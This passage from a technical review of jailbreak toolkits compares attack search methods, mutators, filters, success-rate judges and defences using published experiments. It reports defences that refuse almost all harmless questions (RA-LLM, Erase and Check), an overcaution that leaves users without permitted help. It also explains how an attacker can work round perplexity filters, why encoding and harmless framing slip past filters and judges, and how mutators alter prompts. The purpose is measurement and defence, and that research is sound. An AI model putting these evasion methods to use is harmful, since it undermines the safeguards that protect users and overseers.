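The "best five" columns give the share of requests on which at least one of the five best templates worked. Learning from earlier results clearly helped, since UCB beat random choice by around 20 points with the best template and 26 with the best five. MCTS-Explore's advantage over UCB is less certain. In 2024 it was 4.0 points for the best template and 3.3 for the best five, but MCTS-Explore's results had standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.6 points across the five runs. Ordinary tree search did slightly worse than UCB, so the tree itself doesn't seem to explain MCTS-Explore's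 advantage. Neither paper tested EXP3.

These gains depend on having many requests. When GPTFuzzer attacks one request and stops at the first success, every seed has an average reward of zero until the run ends. The seeds' UCB scores then differ only in the bonus, so UCB picks the seed with the fewest trials, which is effectively round-robin. MCTS-Explore does the same, because its tree contains only the original seeds until a rewrite succeeds. A judge that gives partial scores could help distinguish between seeds before the first success.

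Starting with good seeds can save far more queries than using a better selection rule. In the 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues tested 46 requests for which every human-written template had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat, allowing up to 500 queries per request.

| Starting seeds | Requests broken | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 177.5 |
| Templates that had worked on at least one other request | 45 of 46 | 105.6 |
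| Five best templates | 46 of 46 | 22.5 |
| Templates that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 358.9 |

Finding the five best templates took 7,700 earlier queries (77 templates on 100 requests). Spread over the 46 requests, that adds about 167 queries each, for a total of 190, slightly more than using all 77 seeds. The initial test saves queries only if the researcher can reuse its results on many more requests.

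With a large budget, the starting seeds mattered much less. In the 50,000-query experiment, the five best templates from a run that began with only failed seeds covered 93% of requests, compared with 96% when the run began with the five best seeds. Exploration is therefore most useful in long runs where one pool serves many requests. In a short run, it can use up most of the budget. EasyJailbreak's GPTFuzzer recipe starts with 76 seeds and runs for at most 100 rounds, so trying every seed once would leave only 24 rounds to use the results.

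That limit is also low by the standards of the original work. In the 2024 tests, GPTFuzzer needed an average of 225 queries per request on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for requests on which all the original templates had failed. Someone who runs the recipe with its default limits may well get a lower success rate than the paper reports.

### Three kinds of Mutator

Zhou and colleagues divide Mutators into three kinds, which differ in the access they need and in cost.

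| Kind | Input | Output | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | One or two prompts, sometimes with earlier results | New text, usually readable | An attacker model | At least one model call per version |
| Gradient-based | Prompt tokens and a reference answer | The prompt with some tokens replaced | A model's weights and gradients | Many calculations on a graphics processor |
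| Rule-based | A request or prompt | An encoded or rearranged version | None | Almost nothing |

Model-written changes include paraphrases, translations and combinations of two templates. The original GPTFuzzer has five such operators, which write a similar template, combine two, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. A language model can return different results for the same instruction, so one seed can produce many versions.

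The model rewriting a template can also follow instructions badly. Yu and colleagues found that models often struggled to insert new material inside a template, so their lengthening operator only adds text at the beginning. A rewrite could also lose the placeholder for the harmful request, and their published instructions for writing a similar template include two reminders to keep it.

Using all five operators gave the highest best-template success rate, 60%. The strongest single operator, combining two templates, reached 47%, and the weakest, shortening, reached 23%. But removing one operator at a time in the 2024 experiments lowered the rate by only 2.2 to 6.4 points, so the operators probably overlap a good deal.

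EasyJailbreak's version of GPTFuzzer may differ from the original. Zhou and colleagues' component table lists a style change and a translation for the recipe, neither of which is among GPTFuzzer's five original operators, and omits the operator that writes a similar template. The table lists a Mutator called GenerateSimilar under ReNeLLM instead, so the mismatch could be a mistake in the table rather than in the code. Anyone reproducing GPTFuzzer would need to check the code.

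Gradient-based Mutators make much smaller changes. For GCG, EasyJailbreak sets the default suffix length to 20 tokens and considers 256 replacements for each position, which gives 5,120 possible changes. It samples 512 of these in each round and has to calculate the loss for each one, because the gradient gives only an approximation.

Rule-based Mutators change a prompt with a fixed procedure, such as Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols) or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. They run quickly and give the same result every time, but the attack fails if the target model can't decode the text.

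The part of the prompt that an attack changes also affects which defences might work. GPTFuzzer changes the template but leaves the harmful request in plain words, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword filter could catch it. Encoding the request hides those words, but a different filter could detect the unusual-looking prompt.

### The three Constraints

In TextAttack, an older toolkit for attacks on classifiers, constraints mainly preserve a text's meaning and grammar. EasyJailbreak's Constraints are closer to predictions that a prompt will fail. A filter that removes a quarter of the prompts saves money only if checking a prompt costs less than a quarter of the cost of querying the target and judging the answer. Even then, it may discard prompts that would have succeeded.

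DeleteOffTopic uses a language model to check whether a prompt still concerns the original request, because an attacker model may gradually turn a harmful request into a harmless one that the target will answer. According to EasyJailbreak's documentation, the code returns 1 if the checking model's output contains "yes" and 0 otherwise. If that model refuses to discuss the prompt, its output will probably not contain "yes", and the filter will treat a relevant prompt as off topic. The same mistake can occur when a prompt's disguise hides the original request from the checking model but not from the target.

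DeleteHarmLess, from ReNeLLM, keeps only prompts that a model classifies as harmful. This removes rewrites that have lost the dangerous part of the request. But many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look innocent, so the filter may discard the best-disguised prompts. It may also keep a violent fictional scene that no longer contains a dangerous request.

PerplexityConstraint removes prompts that are too unpredictable to a language model. Its default threshold is a perplexity of 500, so it keeps a prompt when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is above 1 in 500. Because this is an average, ordinary text can offset a highly improbable passage. For example, a prompt might have 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and a 20-token suffix in which each token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt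 has a perplexity of about 69, so it passes.

Defenders can check parts of a prompt instead of the whole. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak protection*, a guide to its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a check on the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end. A prompt that passes EasyJailbreak's filter could fail this check.

The filter can also reject prompts that the target can interpret, because encoded text and languages that the scoring model handles poorly can have high perplexity. Adding this filter to Cipher could therefore remove much of the attack. Very long prompts introduce a smaller error. EasyJailbreak's default settings appear to split them into separate blocks of 512 tokens, and the first words of each block would then be scored as less predictable than they are because the scoring model doesn't receive the preceding text.

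None of the 12 recipes in the component table uses PerplexityConstraint, so it is an option for people building their own attacks. It makes sense when the target has a similar filter, but otherwise it may discard prompts that would have worked.

### Running times

Zhou and colleagues reported that five prompt-optimisation attacks, GPTFuzzer, PAIR, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN and GCG, took 764.4 hours in total on Llama-2-7B-Chat, or roughly 32 days. The same five took 803.9 hours on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The fastest group, JailBroken, DeepInception and ICA, used fixed human-written prompts.

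The paper's discussion of these totals doesn't divide them among the five attacks, give the hardware or the number of requests, or specify whether the hours are elapsed time or the combined time of several processors. If each attack ran on all 520 AdvBench instructions, the 7B total would average about 18 minutes per request, but GCG and PAIR work so differently that this average wouldn't describe either one.

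The total time was only 5% higher for the 13B model, which is also hard to interpret because that model has nearly twice as many parameters. Attacker models and judges may have taken up much of the time. AutoDAN, ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer also succeeded more often on the larger model, so some runs may have stopped sooner.

On Llama 2, Cipher, which encodes each request without any search, had higher success rates than AutoDAN, the best optimisation attack. Cipher reached 61% on the 7B model and 90% on the 13B model, compared with 51% and 72% for AutoDAN. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimisation attacks make up for their slowness with higher success rates on Llama 2. This is true when they are compared with the fixed prompts, none of which exceeded 8% on either model, but not when they are compared with Cipher.

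## How the toolkits decide whether an attack worked

Success rates such as Cipher's 61% and AutoDAN's 51% on Llama-2-7B-Chat depend on which judge scores the answers. EasyJailbreak's recipes use different Evaluators during the search, but Zhou and colleagues rescored the final answers with GPT-4-turbo, using instructions from GPTFuzzer. Having a single judge made the attacks easier to compare, but any systematic error by GPT-4-turbo affected the whole set of results.

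### Rules, classifiers, prompted models and votes

The simplest judges are text rules. Some count an attack as a success if the answer contains no refusal phrases. Others count it as a success only if the answer starts with an expected phrase of agreement. An answer that neither refuses nor agrees in the expected words therefore counts as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second.

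Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built the PandaGuard toolkit, published their list of opening phrases they count as refusals. It includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "As an" and "Hello!". An answer that began "As an example" would therefore count as a refusal, and "I won't help with that" would count as a successful jailbreak because it matches nothing on the list.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled answers. GPTFuzzer's classifier, for example, was fine-tuned on about 6,160 human-labelled answers. Classifiers are fast, but they can do badly on answers unlike their training examples.

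A prompted model is a general chat model with written instructions for grading. Anyone can change how it grades by editing the instructions, without new training data. But its verdicts depend on both the wording and the model, so an update to a commercial model can also change them.

Toolkits can also combine judges. In a vote, each judge scores the answer separately and the majority verdict is used. In a debate, several models with different roles discuss the answer over multiple rounds before reaching a verdict.

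Human labels are the usual standard for testing all of these methods, although people also disagree about borderline answers. They are too expensive for most large experiments. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a Tsinghua University toolkit for judging whether jailbreaks succeeded, reports that one team paid its annotators $27.50 an hour.

### EasyJailbreak's test on 400 answers

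Zhou and colleagues compared five judges on 400 human-labelled answers. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that a judge finds. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Time for 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 66.75% | 73.98% | 40.20% | 1 second |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 90.50% | 84.49% | 3.92% | 15 seconds |
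| Llama Guard 7B | 79.75% | 64.29% | 5.39% | 3.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 85.50% | 85.71% | 14.71% | 3 minutes |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.50% | 94.38% | 7.35% | 12 minutes |

These rates imply that the set contained 196 successes and 204 failures. The rules wrongly counted 82 of the failures as successes, compared with 15 for GPT-4-turbo and 8 for the classifier. GPT-4-turbo was the most accurate judge overall because it missed far fewer real successes than the classifier. It judged 12 more of the 400 answers correctly than the classifier but took 48 times as long.

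The paper doesn't specify which attacks or target models produced the 400 answers, or how many people labelled each one, so it's hard to know how well the error rates apply elsewhere.

### How judge errors change a success rate

Let $p$ be the share of answers that people would call successful. A judge correctly finds a share TPR of those, and it adds a share FPR of the remaining answers by mistake:

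$$\text{measured ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\times p+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

With EasyJailbreak's error rates, the three main judges would give these results:

| True rate | Text rules | GPTFuzzer classifier | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 50% | 28% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 90% | 71% | 76% | 86% |

When an attack's true success rate is 60%, the rules give the right figure, but only because their missed successes and false alarms happen to cancel out. The rules also understate the differences between attacks' success rates. When the true rate rises from 30% to 60%, the measured rate rises by only 10 points.

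If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{\text{measured ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This correction assumes that the error rates are the same in the new experiment, and EasyJailbreak's results show that they aren't always. With a fixed false positive rate of 7.35%, GPT-4-turbo should mark about 7% of answers as successful even for an attack that never works. Yet Zhou and colleagues reported 0% for several combinations of attack and model, including GCG on GPT-4. Flat refusals are probably easy to judge, while the 400 test answers must have included harder cases.

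If TPR and FPR were the same for every attack, errors would distort the success rates but leave the attacks in the right order. The order can change when one attack produces answers that are harder to judge. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 30% of requests and attack B on 20%, and the judge finds 90% of the successes for both. If its FPR is 4% for A but 30% for B, whose failures look like compliance, the measured rates are 30% for A and 42% for B. (These numbers are invented.)

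Published results contain similar reversals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack with a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as measured by a text rule. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked less safe than Sonnet instead of safer.

Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. EasyJailbreak's PAIR recipe can send 25 prompts for one request, and the attack counts as successful if any one of them works. If all 25 failed and the judge's errors were independent, a false positive rate of 3.92% would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. The errors are probably correlated, because the prompts and answers resemble one another, so the actual figure could be lower.

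*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with BoN, an attack that generates many versions of a prompt. In one comparison, BoN initially had the highest attack success rate. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real, and BoN's rate became the lowest. This correction removes false successes but doesn't restore real ones that the judge missed. The researchers recommend collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first.

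### JailbreakEval's comparison of 20 judges

Ran and colleagues reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers released between May 2023 and April 2024 and found no agreed way to judge whether an attack worked. Mazeika and colleagues found the same in a smaller sample. Text rules were the second most common method, at 23.1% of uses, followed by human labelling. Closed chat models such as GPT-4 had become widely used to judge attacks by 2024.

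JailbreakEval packages many of these judges so that researchers can run them on the same answers. The group tested 20 judges and a five-judge vote on two human-labelled collections: 1,000 answers from JAILJUDGE, a set built for testing jailbreak judges, and 2,000 pairs of answers from Safe-RLHF, a safety-training dataset. A selection of the results shows how much the choice of data mattered:

| Judge | Safe-RLHF accuracy | Safe-RLHF recall | JAILJUDGE accuracy | JAILJUDGE recall |
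|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG's refusal phrases | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BeaverTails classifier | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI chat model with detailed instructions | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Vote of five judges | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

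Accuracy can be misleading here because the two collections have different shares of successes. The published rates imply that about 58% of the Safe-RLHF answers were successes, so a judge that labeled every answer a success would score 0.58. Matching against GCG's refusal phrases labeled almost every answer a success and scored 0.59. On JAILJUDGE, labeling every answer a failure would score about 0.69, slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service. Moderation services look for overtly harmful language and can miss dangerous instructions in calm, technical prose.

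The GPTFuzzer classifier was 71% and 82% accurate on the two collections, compared with 90.5% in EasyJailbreak's test, and it missed more than 40% of the successful attacks in each. It may have learned patterns that were common in EasyJailbreak's answers but rarer in these collections.

The BeaverTails classifier came first on Safe-RLHF, and the OpenAI chat model came first on JAILJUDGE. The BeaverTails classifier and the Safe-RLHF dataset come from research teams with several members in common, so similar questions or labelling rules could have given the classifier an advantage that it would not have had on JAILJUDGE.

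The vote came second on both collections. Ran and colleagues suggest that its weaker judges lowered its accuracy. The judges must also have made many of the same errors. If their mistakes were independent, five judges that were each right 80% of the time, roughly the level of these five, would reach 94% by majority, but the vote reached only 81% and 86%. It did avoid the large drops that some individual judges had, so it is a reasonable choice for a researcher who doesn't know which judge suits the data.

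### The same answers under different judges

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at China Telecom's AI institute compared judges on a larger range of attacks in *TeleAI-Safety*. They ran 19 attacks on an undefended Vicuna-7B and scored the results with 19 judges. The table shows the success rates that ten of the judges gave for four attacks.

| Judge | GCG | PAIR | MultiLingual | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
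| Rule: expected opening | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rule: refusal phrases | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| ShieldLM | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
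| RADAR (debate) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The success rate of the GCG attack ranges from 0% to 95% on the same answers, depending on how they are scored. Two text-matching rules give 0% and 93%. The first requires an answer to begin with an expected phrase, while the second only requires that it contain no refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues credit both rules to AISafetyLab, an earlier Tsinghua toolkit. The 0% is odd because GCG tries to make the target model begin with a phrase of agreement. The rule may have been checking for a different phrase.

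Judges that use models rather than crude rules also disagree. For GCG, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a success rate of 46% and GPT-4 gave 88%, while ByteDance's Doubao gave 31%, the lowest figure among the commercial chat models. PAIR was one of the strongest attacks according to GPT-5, at 97%, but one of the weaker ones according to the HarmBench classifier, at 18%. For MultiLingual, the GPTFuzzer classifier gave 95% and no other judge gave more than 38%. The classifier's training may not have prepared it for translated answers.

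The exception is AutoDAN, which all 19 judges scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including ShieldGemma, which gave 16 of the other attacks 0.04 or less. The paper doesn't mention this agreement. A fault in storing or processing the answers could be the cause. That seems at least as likely as an even split between blatantly harmful answers and obvious refusals, which would hardly explain why judges with such different rules gave nearly identical scores. Until someone checks the files, AutoDAN's 50% isn't good evidence about either the attack or the judges.

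Chen and colleagues had no human labels for this comparison, so it measures how much the judges disagree, not how accurate they are. RADAR, the group's own debate judge, gave PAIR a success rate of 2%, while most of the chat models gave it more than 95%. The group presents RADAR as a step towards a more objective standard, but these results can't show whether it was suitably strict or missed real successes.

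The lack of labels also affects the paper's main results. Its success rates for attacks on Vicuna-7B match the averages over all 19 judges, so GCG's 58% combines rates that range from 0% to 95% depending on the judge. Adding or removing a few judges could change that figure considerably, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

Shen and colleagues found similar disagreement when they used PandaGuard to test 49 models on 100 requests. They compared a refusal rule with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, each prompted to grade answers from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as a success. The refusal rule consistently gave higher success rates than any of the three graders.

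The group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between the refusal rule and the prompted models, it ranged from 0.071 to 0.126.

Suppose a prompted model finds 10 successes in 100 answers, and a rule finds 50, including 8 of those 10. The two agree on 56 answers, but they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is only 0.12. Kappa can thus be this low even when the rule finds most of the successes that the model finds. PandaGuard's strict threshold probably contributed to the gap, since the model counts an answer with a score of 9 as a failure, while the rule usually counts it as a success.

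The prompted models also differed from one another despite using the same instructions, with GPT-4o the strictest. The judges agreed more about sexual content and harassment than about malware and economic harm, where education may be harder to distinguish from assistance.

### Compliance and useful harm

Much of this disagreement is about what a judge should count as a success. Determining whether an answer gives the attacker something usable, as a judge of harm must, is a much stricter test than a refusal rule, which checks whether the model declined to answer.

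*AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of DeepInception, which places a request inside nested fictional scenes, using 50 requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. DeepInception had a 40% success rate against a version of Vicuna trained to unlearn harmful answers, and 42% when the model checked its own output. But many of the answers were just fictional stories or repetitions of the question, without precise or harmful information, so the defences may have worked much better than the success rates suggest.

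StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark from Souly and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure usefulness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a version of its grading instructions. The judge first records whether the model refused, then gives the answer separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is. A vague answer should therefore score lower than a detailed one, even if neither contains a refusal.

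Souly and colleagues found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, and that attacks which got past safety training tended to make the target less capable. A model may answer a heavily disguised request, but less well than it would answer a plain question. A refusal rule can't detect this loss. At the time, StrongREJECT's scores matched human judgments at least as closely as those of the alternatives the group tested.

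*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the answer to reflect the intent of the original request and be complete, clear and on topic. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, collected GPT-4o-mini's answers to 60 harmful questions under 11 attacks. They removed answers with refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the rest. On a sample of 100, three annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86.

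The results imply that only 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, were successes. A refusal rule would have counted nearly all 330 as successes. The table includes the attack success rate (ASR) that each judge would have produced on this set, calculated from its precision and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% | 22% |
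| JailMeter, small version | 95.15% | 88.00% | 90.41% | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% | 8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% | 35% |
| HarmBench instructions, prompted model | 79.70% | 52.68% | 80.82% | 34% |
| Refusal phrases plus Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% | 92% |

The Llama Guard judge found none of the 73 successes, yet its accuracy was 77.88%, the same as that of a judge that always answers "no". StrongREJECT was only three points more accurate because it missed about three-quarters of the successes. JailbreakRadar overcounted successes because it treated almost any relevant, affirmative answer as a jailbreak.

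JailMeter tries to separate the useful part of an answer from the material that the attack has added, such as a story or a block of code. It works in four steps:

1. A model divides the answer into short passages.
2. A second model picks out the passages that address the original request.
3. Two more models check whether the selection is relevant and concise. Their feedback goes back to the second model, which revises the selection until its quality score stops improving or the process reaches a limit.
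4. A final model compares the selected passages with the request and gives a verdict.

The quality score is $s_{\mathrm{rel}}-\beta(1-s_{\mathrm{con}})$, where $s_{\mathrm{rel}}$ measures relevance, $s_{\mathrm{con}}$ measures conciseness and $\beta$ sets the penalty for unnecessary material. The final model alone was 87.88% accurate. One round of selecting passages raised this to 90.91%, and the full process reached 97.27%, so both the selection and the feedback seem to help.

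This approach may also explain some of the disagreement over PAIR. Attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request can drift off topic, which EasyJailbreak's DeleteOffTopic filter is meant to catch. Huang and colleagues found that a judge that misses this drift may record a success. For several attacks that rewrite or break up requests, they measured success rates much lower than those originally reported.

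However, the 97% figure has important limits. The same group designed the standard, the test set and the judge. It also tested different values of $\beta$ on 200 of the same 330 answers, although the value made little difference. More seriously, accuracy fell to 91.21% when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini inside JailMeter, and to 79.39% with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers recommend GPT-4o-mini because its verdicts best matched their human labels, so some of its advantage could be specific to this set. GPT-4o-mini also wrote all the answers in the test.

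JailMeter is also slow. It took an average of 54 seconds and about ten model calls to judge each answer, while GPT-4-turbo took less than two seconds in EasyJailbreak's test. Judging all 25 answers from a full PAIR run one at a time would take more than 22 minutes per request. The smaller version needs one call and about 19 seconds, so it is more practical for scoring final answers but still slow for guiding a search.

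The strict standard can also understate risk, because an incomplete answer that counts as a failure under JailMeter's labels might still give an attacker the one detail they were missing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, instead counts partially successful answers as successes when it reduces human labels to yes or no. Both choices are reasonable, but a judge that follows one will appear inaccurate on data labelled by the other.

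### The best-supported judges

JailMeter has the strongest result among the judges tested on difficult answers, but that result comes from its own group's data. The evidence is better for its general approach, comparing relevant passages with the original request, than for its exact accuracy. Experiments that removed parts of the process show that each step helps, and the approach directly addresses the empty answers that Souly and colleagues and the AISafetyLab group had found.

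For large experiments, a good classifier is still a sensible choice when its training data resemble the answers it will judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers from the validation set for HarmBench's classifier. A dedicated safety classifier found 97.4% of the successes, with 83.5% precision. Three models prompted to act as judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but found only 6% to 65% of the successes. On JailMeter's answers, however, the HarmBench classifier's precision was 53%.

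Prompted models do best with detailed instructions, as the OpenAI model did on JAILJUDGE, but a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT's precision and recall fell to zero when they used GPT-5.1 to apply its instructions. Prompted judges can also be easy to fool. In the 2026 reliability study, harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge. A single refusal sentence at the start reversed it in 39% to 88% of cases. An attack that produces such framing could therefore look much weaker than it is.

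The evidence for voting is weaker than its popularity might suggest. JailbreakEval's vote was steady but never the best, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined attacks and defences, concludes that no judging strategy clearly matches human judgment best. These comparisons offer even less evidence for debate, because TeleAI-Safety reports its RADAR results without human labels.

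The reliability study recommends that researchers label a sample of the answers from their own experiments and publish the judge's precision and recall along with the ASR. The sample needs enough real successes to estimate recall precisely. A sample of 200 answers with a true success rate of 30% would contain about 60 successes, and an estimated recall of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Researchers comparing several attacks would need a sample from each, because a judge that works well on PAIR's answers may fail on DeepInception's.

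## Later Chinese toolkits: AISafetyLab, PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT

EasyJailbreak has no defence component, works only with text and doesn't support continuing conversations. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Chinese research groups released four more toolkits that each address at least one of these gaps.

| Toolkit | Released | Attacks | Defences | Judges | Models in main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
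| EasyJailbreak | March 2024 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| AISafetyLab | February 2025 | 13 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| PandaGuard | May 2025 | 19 | 12 | 4 | 49 |
| TeleAI-Safety | December 2025 | 19 | 29 | 19 | 14 |
| OpenRT | January 2026 | 37 | 0 | 2 kinds | 20 |

The figure of seven judges for EasyJailbreak is a count by Shen and colleagues, who built PandaGuard.

The later toolkits kept most of EasyJailbreak's attacks but much less of its design. AISafetyLab, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT each include 11 of its 12 recipes, all except CodeChameleon. Only AISafetyLab still has separate modules for choosing and changing prompts.

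### AISafetyLab

AISafetyLab comes from the Conversational AI group at Tsinghua University and researchers at Beihang University. Its attack code has four modules. Init loads the models and requests, Mutate changes prompts, Select ranks them, and Feedback supplies the signals that guide the next change. Mutate and Select correspond to EasyJailbreak's Mutator and Selector. AISafetyLab has no counterpart to the Constraint, but only two EasyJailbreak recipes used one.

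The main addition is 16 defences. Three retrain the model, and the other 13 work while it is in use. Six of these screen or rewrite the prompt, five change how the model produces its answer, and two check or correct the finished answer. Users can combine several of the 13, such as a prompt filter and an answer check.

Zhang and colleagues ran all 13 attacks against each defence on Vicuna-7B, which they chose because its own safety training is weak. They used 50 requests from HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They also measured how often each defence refused questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table gives the results for eight of the defences.

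| Defence | Method | Average ASR | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier screens the prompt | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Instructions put safety before helpfulness | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| RA-LLM | Deletes random parts of the prompt and checks the model's reactions | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Self Evaluation | A model checks the answer | 12.9% | 29.2% |
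| Safe Unlearning | Training removes harmful answers | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Erase and Check | Deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains | 23.1% | 99.6% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects unpredictable text | 35.1% | 5.2% |
| Safety tuning | Training on safe examples | 56.8% | 6.4% |

RA-LLM and Erase and Check would be almost useless in a chatbot that has to answer questions like those in XSTest. Ordinary questions contain fewer alarming words, so the two defences would probably refuse them less often. Erase and Check did badly even as a strict filter. It refused nearly every harmless question, yet AutoDAN still succeeded on 66% of harmful requests and MultiLingual on 36%, the same as with no defence.

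The perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 82% to 2% without refusing any more harmless questions, but PAIR stayed at 64% and DeepInception at 70%. Those two attacks produce readable prose, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to reject.

Prompt Guard stopped every attack in this table with no measured downside, but that result probably overstates its strength. The paper doesn't describe any attack that tried to get past the classifier itself, and an attacker who knew about the filter could search for prompts that it accepts. In the later TeleAI-Safety tests, DeepInception still had a 37% success rate against a Vicuna-7B protected by Prompt Guard.

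With only 50 requests, a single success rate can have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small gaps between defences mean little. In one of the larger changes, a defence called ICD, which adds examples of safe refusals to the prompt, raised the success rate of the Jailbroken attack from 46% to 72%, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

### PandaGuard

PandaGuard comes mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It treats an attack as an interaction between an attacker, a defender, a target model and a judge. For Shen and colleagues, the defender's goal is a low average score from the judge. Over $n$ harmful requests, that average is

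$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(D(M, A(h_i))\big)$$

Here $A(h_i)$ is the prompt that the attacker makes from request $h_i$. The model $M$ answers with the defence $D$ in place, and the judge $J$ gives higher scores to more successful jailbreaks. The toolkit measures this average but does not try to reduce it.

The paper calls these components agents, though some are too simple for the term. One judge is a list of refusal phrases, and several attackers are fixed templates. A researcher can replace one component and keep the other three the same. EasyJailbreak allows this for the target and the judge, but PandaGuard adds the defender and treats the attacker as a single unit. For instance, GPTFuzzer's rules for selecting seeds are inside the code for that attack.

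PandaGuard can also run a protected model as a chat program or make it available to other software. A company could therefore test a defence and then use the same code in a product.

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues tested 49 models with 19 attacks and nine of the toolkit's 12 defences. The experiment covered 100 requests from JailbreakBench and used about 3 billion tokens. An attack counted as successful only if the judge scored it 10 out of 10, which keeps the success rates low by the standards of this field. The best attack, a random search for a suffix, averaged 24%. AIM, an old role-play template from a website of shared jailbreaks, came second with 15%, and rewriting the request in the past tense came third with 13%.

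The average attack success rate was below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 without any added defence, and above 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and the small model Qwen3-1.7B. But an attacker can choose whichever method works best, and a model with a 3% average over 19 attacks could resist 18 of them completely and still fail on 57% of requests under the remaining one.

All the attacks that needed an attacker model used Llama-3.1-8B, so none had an unfair advantage from a more capable one. However, this choice may have favoured fixed templates, which need no attacker model, over methods such as PAIR that depend on how well the attacker model writes.

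Defences typically reduced success rates by a third to a half, at some cost.

- **Semantic SmoothLLM** creates several variations of the prompt and combines the model's answers. It was among the strongest defences, but defences of this type used up to five times as many tokens as an unprotected model.
- **SelfDefense**, in which the model checks its own work, also reduced attacks strongly but noticeably lowered the quality of ordinary answers. The researchers measured quality with AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, and the worst losses among the defences were about 25%.
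- **The perplexity filter** preserved quality but gave weaker protection.
- **Paraphrasing the prompt** was a reasonable compromise.

The AISafetyLab results also support paraphrasing as a compromise. Paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 61.2% to 37.9%, and the model refused only 3.6% of the harmless questions, fewer than it did without protection.

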